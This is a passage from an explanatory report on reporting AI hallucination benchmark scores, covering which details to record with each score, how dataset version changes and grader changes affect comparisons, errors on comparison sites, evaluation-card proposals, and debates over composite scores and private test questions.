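| Gemini 3 Pro: 13.6% on Vectara, 88% on AA-Omniscience | Difference of definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro: 88% at launch and 91% later, both on AA-Omniscience v1 | Change over time, with the cause unknown |
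| GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% from OpenAI, 51% from Artificial Analysis | Unexplained, though the formula may account for part of it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1: net scores of 48 and 46 on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Too close to call without results for each question |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: 92% and 51% on AA-Omniscience v1 | Real difference between models |

The last conclusion is the best supported, because the 41-point gap is many times the margin of error, accuracy did not fall, and any bias in the OpenAI grader toward OpenAI models would probably have helped both models.

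## Reporting scores so that they can be compared

OpenAI's 4.2% score for GPT-6 Astra remains unexplained because the company published almost nothing about the test. Publishers can avoid this problem by giving eleven details with each score. Most of these details take only a few words.

### The minimum record

| What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Property tested | Taking a true but unsupported addition to a summary for a false statement about the world |
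| Benchmark and dataset version | Quoting GPT-5's 1.4% as if it came from Vectara's current articles |
| Formula, with raw counts | Reading Claude Fable 5.1's 69% as 69 wrong answers per 100 questions |
| Grader and its version | Crediting a model with an improvement that came from a new grader |
| Exact model configuration | Applying a maximum-effort score to the default setting |
| Run date | Applying an old build's score to a new build with the same name |
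| Snapshot date | Quoting a figure that the publisher has since corrected |
| Number of items | Trusting a rate from 66 summaries as much as one from 7,731 |
| Margin of error | Treating a one-point lead as a real difference |
| Who ran the test | Mistaking a developer's claim for an independent result |
| Link to an archived copy | Losing the evidence when the live page changes |

If space is short, the raw counts should be the last thing cut. A reader can use the numbers of correct, wrong, partial and abstained answers to apply any scoring formula and to work out the number of items and a basic margin of error. For a summarisation test, the equivalent counts are the articles sent, the summaries written and the summaries flagged.

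Reporting counts also makes missing results easier to spot. A missing result was probably behind Claude 4.1 Opus's 0% hallucination rate in March 2026. Jackson and colleagues gave Claude 4 Opus 0% on the same leaderboard, and the accuracy data had no entry for either model. Written as "0 wrong out of 0", the score would have looked like a fault straight away instead of a record.

Artificial Analysis could easily publish counts of correct answers. Its charts round accuracy to the nearest percent, but the March page's code contained 0.559 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.5525 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those figures correspond to 3,354 and 3,315 correct answers out of 6,000.

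The same data show why a model's name is not enough to identify a score. Two rows were named "DeepSeek V3.2", with accuracies of 33% and 24%, and two were named "Gemini 3 Flash", with 54% and 46%. In each pair, the higher score was for the model with reasoning switched on. Only the web address in each row showed this, so anyone who copied just the names and scores would have lost the distinction.

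Each row also had a field for whether the figure was the developer's own claim, and it was "false" in every row. A site that mixes developers' claims with independent tests needs such a field even more.

The reported number of items should account for questions that never got a response. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, manually reviews any that still fail, and withholds results if persistent failures have affected them. If every provider of a closed model blocks a question, the model's score may fall, though the firm considers this effect immaterial. The firm is probably right, but publishing the number of blocked questions would let readers check.

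### One row and one sentence

Most of the record fits in one table row, with the archive link in a note below. These two rows are for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Setting | Test | Property | Result | Grader | Run by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Vectara, 7,731 new articles | Faithfulness | 13.6% ± 0.8 of summaries flagged | HHEM, version not stated | Vectara | Published November 2025 |
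| High effort, no tools | AA-Omniscience v1, 6,000 questions | Factual correctness | 3,354 correct, about 2,400 wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Artificial Analysis | Read March 2026 |

Even these rows have gaps. Vectara's announcement does not give Gemini 3 Pro's answer rate, so the number of summaries behind the 13.6% is unknown. The exact date when Artificial Analysis changed graders is also unknown, so either grader could have scored the answers on the March page. The number of wrong answers is approximate because it comes from a rounded net score. Writing "not stated" is better than omitting a field because it shows the reader what to ask the publisher.

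A journalist usually has room for one sentence, which should name the tester and the model, describe the task in ordinary words, and give a count out of 100. For example, "In a test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, answered about 68 of every 100 specialised questions correctly from memory and about 22 wrongly." This sentence doesn't need the term "hallucination rate", which most readers would take to mean the share of all answers that are wrong. The other details can go in a linked note.

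### Three defective sentences

The sentence "GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 51%" omits the test, the denominator and the setting. A better version is: "Artificial Analysis reported on 9 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and without web search, gave wrong answers to 51% of the AA-Omniscience v1 questions that it did not answer correctly." This version is accurate but hard to read. A writer who had the raw counts could instead give the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

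The sentence "GPT-5's hallucination rate has jumped from 1.4% to more than 10%" compares results from two datasets and presents the difference as a change in the model. A corrected version would be: "In November 2025, Vectara introduced longer and harder test articles, and its detector flagged more than 10% of GPT-5's summaries of them. An earlier figure of 1.4%, for GPT-5 at high effort, comes from the old articles, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether the model got worse."

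Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rates of 13.6% on Vectara and 88% on AA-Omniscience should be reported separately. Their average, 51%, doesn't describe anything the model did, and it would fall to 27% if the second rate were first converted to wrong answers per 100 questions, about 41. Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience also happens to be 51%, so a reader who saw the average might conclude that the two models are equally reliable. A report could instead say: "Vectara's detector flagged 13.6% of the summaries that Gemini 3 Pro wrote from supplied articles in late 2025. In a separate test of specialised questions, the model answered about 41 of every 100 wrongly from memory."

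### Reporting a change of version

When a publisher replaces a dataset, it should test the same models on both versions, with the same builds, settings and grader. It has to do this at the changeover, because closed models can't be tested once their developers withdraw them. The set should include weak and strong models, since a new dataset may affect them differently. The publisher can then show both series of scores side by side, with a visible break and a note of what changed.

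A report should never join scores from versions 1 and 1.1 of AA-Omniscience into one trend. A line from Astra's 51% on version 1 in September 2026 to Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on version 1.1 would look like a sudden advance by the whole industry. Part of the drop may be real, but the two scores also come from different sets of questions.

Rescaling old scores to match new ones can give badly wrong results. Statistics offices join old and new price series by multiplying one of them by a fixed factor, calculated from a period when they had both, which works if the factor is roughly the same for everything in the series. When Vectara's leaderboard moved to new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate was multiplied by 1.1 and gpt-oss-120B's by more than 4, so any single factor would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Adding a fixed number of points would fail on AA-Omniscience, where most net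 scores fell but Fable 5.1's rose.

Vectara ran many of the old leaderboard's models on the new articles and called the result a new baseline, but it didn't print those models' old and new rates together. It also didn't give the new dataset a version number, so "Vectara's hallucination leaderboard" can refer to results on either set of articles. Vectara presented the larger dataset as a protection against chance results, but it gave no margins of error in the announcement.

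Artificial Analysis handled its change better, by numbering the new version, listing the kinds of changes and giving a clear warning. The main omission is that its chart comparing the two versions covers only the net score. People quote the hallucination rate more often, but no equivalent chart shows how much of a change in that rate came from the new questions. The firm could easily add one, since it has the rates for both versions.

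### Errors in secondary reporting

Many people first see these scores on comparison sites, which copy them from several leaderboards. Suprmind, a software vendor, reports familiar errors in the published revision log for its own comparison page. It says the page had mixed up figures for models with similar names, kept launch scores after the leaderboards changed, and presented estimates as leaderboard values.

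The minimum record would have made each of these errors easier to catch. The exact configuration distinguishes the two rows called "DeepSeek V3.2". With a snapshot date, readers can see that a launch score may be out of date. An estimate has no archived leaderboard page to link to, so the empty link field would show that the score is an estimate.

One correction in the log appears to be mistaken. According to the entry, no source supports a 0% hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus. The March 2026 leaderboard did show that figure, so whoever first copied it may have copied it correctly from a faulty page. Without an archived copy, an editor checking the live leaderboard months later would naturally conclude that somebody had made the number up.

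The log is a vendor's account of its own work, and outsiders can't tell which errors it leaves out. It also covers only one page, so it doesn't show how common such errors are elsewhere. Still, publishing a log is better than changing figures silently, as OpenAI did with Astra's rate.

### Proposals for a common record

Researchers have proposed more general formats for recording AI test results, and two of them have almost the same name. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and identified three problems with current reports: other people can't reproduce the tests, readers have trouble finding or understanding the results, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them. The paper proposes publishing a concise summary with an evaluation, in a format it calls preliminary and offers as a guide for future standards.

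*Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further by combining information about the benchmark, the test run and the model in one record, with fields drawn from 52 papers and 10 interviews. Four signals help readers judge whether others could reproduce the result, how complete its documentation is, where it came from and what risks that carries, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers and non-researchers see the record in different forms.

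For hallucination rates, the comparability signal is the most useful, because a complete record can still mislead someone who doesn't know which fields have to match. Even if GPT-5's two Vectara rates were both perfectly documented, a warning that they come from different datasets would still help. The advantage of a short card like that of Dhar and colleagues is that a small team could probably fill one in by hand.

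*Evaluation Cards* introduces a monitoring tool and applies it to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give about 3.7 million results, so the collection covers at most 2.8% of the possible pairs. Comparisons are hard partly because two models often haven't been tested on the same benchmark.

These numbers show that the format can work on a large scale, but not that publishers have adopted it, because a monitoring tool can process published results without the publishers' cooperation. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard has neither kind of card. Adoption would mean that leaderboards and developers filled in the records themselves, including details that only they know, such as the grader's version and the number of test items.

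A shared format doesn't guarantee useful content either. The March 2026 AA-Omniscience page already described its data using schema.org, a standard vocabulary that helps search engines read web pages. Its entry for measurement technique was "Independent test run by Artificial Analysis on dedicated hardware", which doesn't identify the grader, the prompt or the dataset version. The suggested citation gave the year as 2025, so anyone who used it in March 2026 would have misdated the figures. A check for empty fields would have passed both entries.

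### The dispute over a single score

A single hallucination score would help buyers who are comparing dozens of models and can't study several rates for each. Combining results in a fixed way would also make it harder for a developer to advertise only its best one. Artificial Analysis makes a similar case for its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of general ability. The firm accepts that the Index won't suit every use but considers it the most useful synthesis available.

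The net score that Jackson and colleagues use for AA-Omniscience is a modest composite of knowledge and calibration. It works reasonably well because both parts come from the same answers to the same questions and the result has a clear meaning, which an average of scores from a summarisation test and a quiz would lack.

Any composite score also needs weights, and these can matter as much as the models' behaviour. The Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 and the hallucination component a weight of 5. With these weights, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.4 of 15 points on version 1.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. Fable 5.1 would score higher only if accuracy had more than about 87% of the combined weight, rather than its current two-thirds. A reader who mostly wants knowledge could reasonably choose such a weight.

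Under the same formula, a model that abstains on every question would score 5 points, because it has no wrong answers and therefore a hallucination rate of 0%. DeepSeek V3.2, with 33% accuracy and an 82% hallucination rate on version 1, would score only 4.2. This is unlikely to distort the overall ranking, because the abstaining model would do very badly on the rest of the Index. A composite made only of hallucination rates would have no other scores to offset the abstaining model's advantage.

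Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, compares models' strengths using the Intelligence Index's category scores and copies the total directly from Artificial Analysis. This is sensible because the category scores show where a model is weak, and copying the total avoids introducing a second version of it. The same approach would suit hallucination scores if a publisher insisted on a composite, provided the weights and separate results appeared beside it. There is little reason to combine faithfulness and factual correctness into one score, because a reader with a particular task in mind usually knows which matters more.

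### Private questions and outside checks

The minimum record doesn't show whether the questions are good. Outsiders need to see the questions to check them, but publishing them makes it harder to keep them out of training data. As a compromise, AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it invited people to try their own models on the public ones.

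A public sample lets outsiders look for wrong reference answers and ambiguous wording. If the publisher chose the sample at random, what they find probably applies to the private questions too, but a hand-picked sample may have fewer faults than the rest. Models score similarly on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience, but this doesn't show that the two parts are equally free of faults, since a few faults in one part would hardly change the scores.

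Publishers could release questions once they retire them. If Artificial Analysis published the private questions it dropped for version 1.1, with their reference answers, outsiders could examine version 1 properly. This would do little harm to the test, which no longer includes those questions. Vectara could do the same with its articles when it next replaces them. The release would come too late for someone choosing a model today, but publishers have more reason to write questions carefully if they know others will eventually read them.

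For a test still in use, an independent reviewer could inspect a random sample confidentially and publish only the error rate. A reviewer who found faults in 10 of 200 questions would estimate that 5% of the whole set was faulty, give or take 3 percentage points. The publisher could also release a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code computed from the file. The hash would identify the exact version of the dataset, because changing even one character would change the hash, but it would not show whether the questions were sound.

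Testers can also share private questions with other organisations. Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks from an office-automation benchmark by the software company Zapier, and 120 private legal tasks from Harvey. Vectara could give its articles to another organisation on similar terms. This would carry some risk of a leak, but Vectara, which sells the detector, would no longer be the only company able to produce the ranking.

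The second tester would need the original prompt, settings and grader as well as the questions. For example, the data company Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, and Artificial Analysis also uses the test's public task set. Surge AI sends each model the original PDF file and grades the answers with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis sends extracted text, with page images for models that accept them, and grades with GPT-5.6 Luna. It lists these differences in a table and warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.
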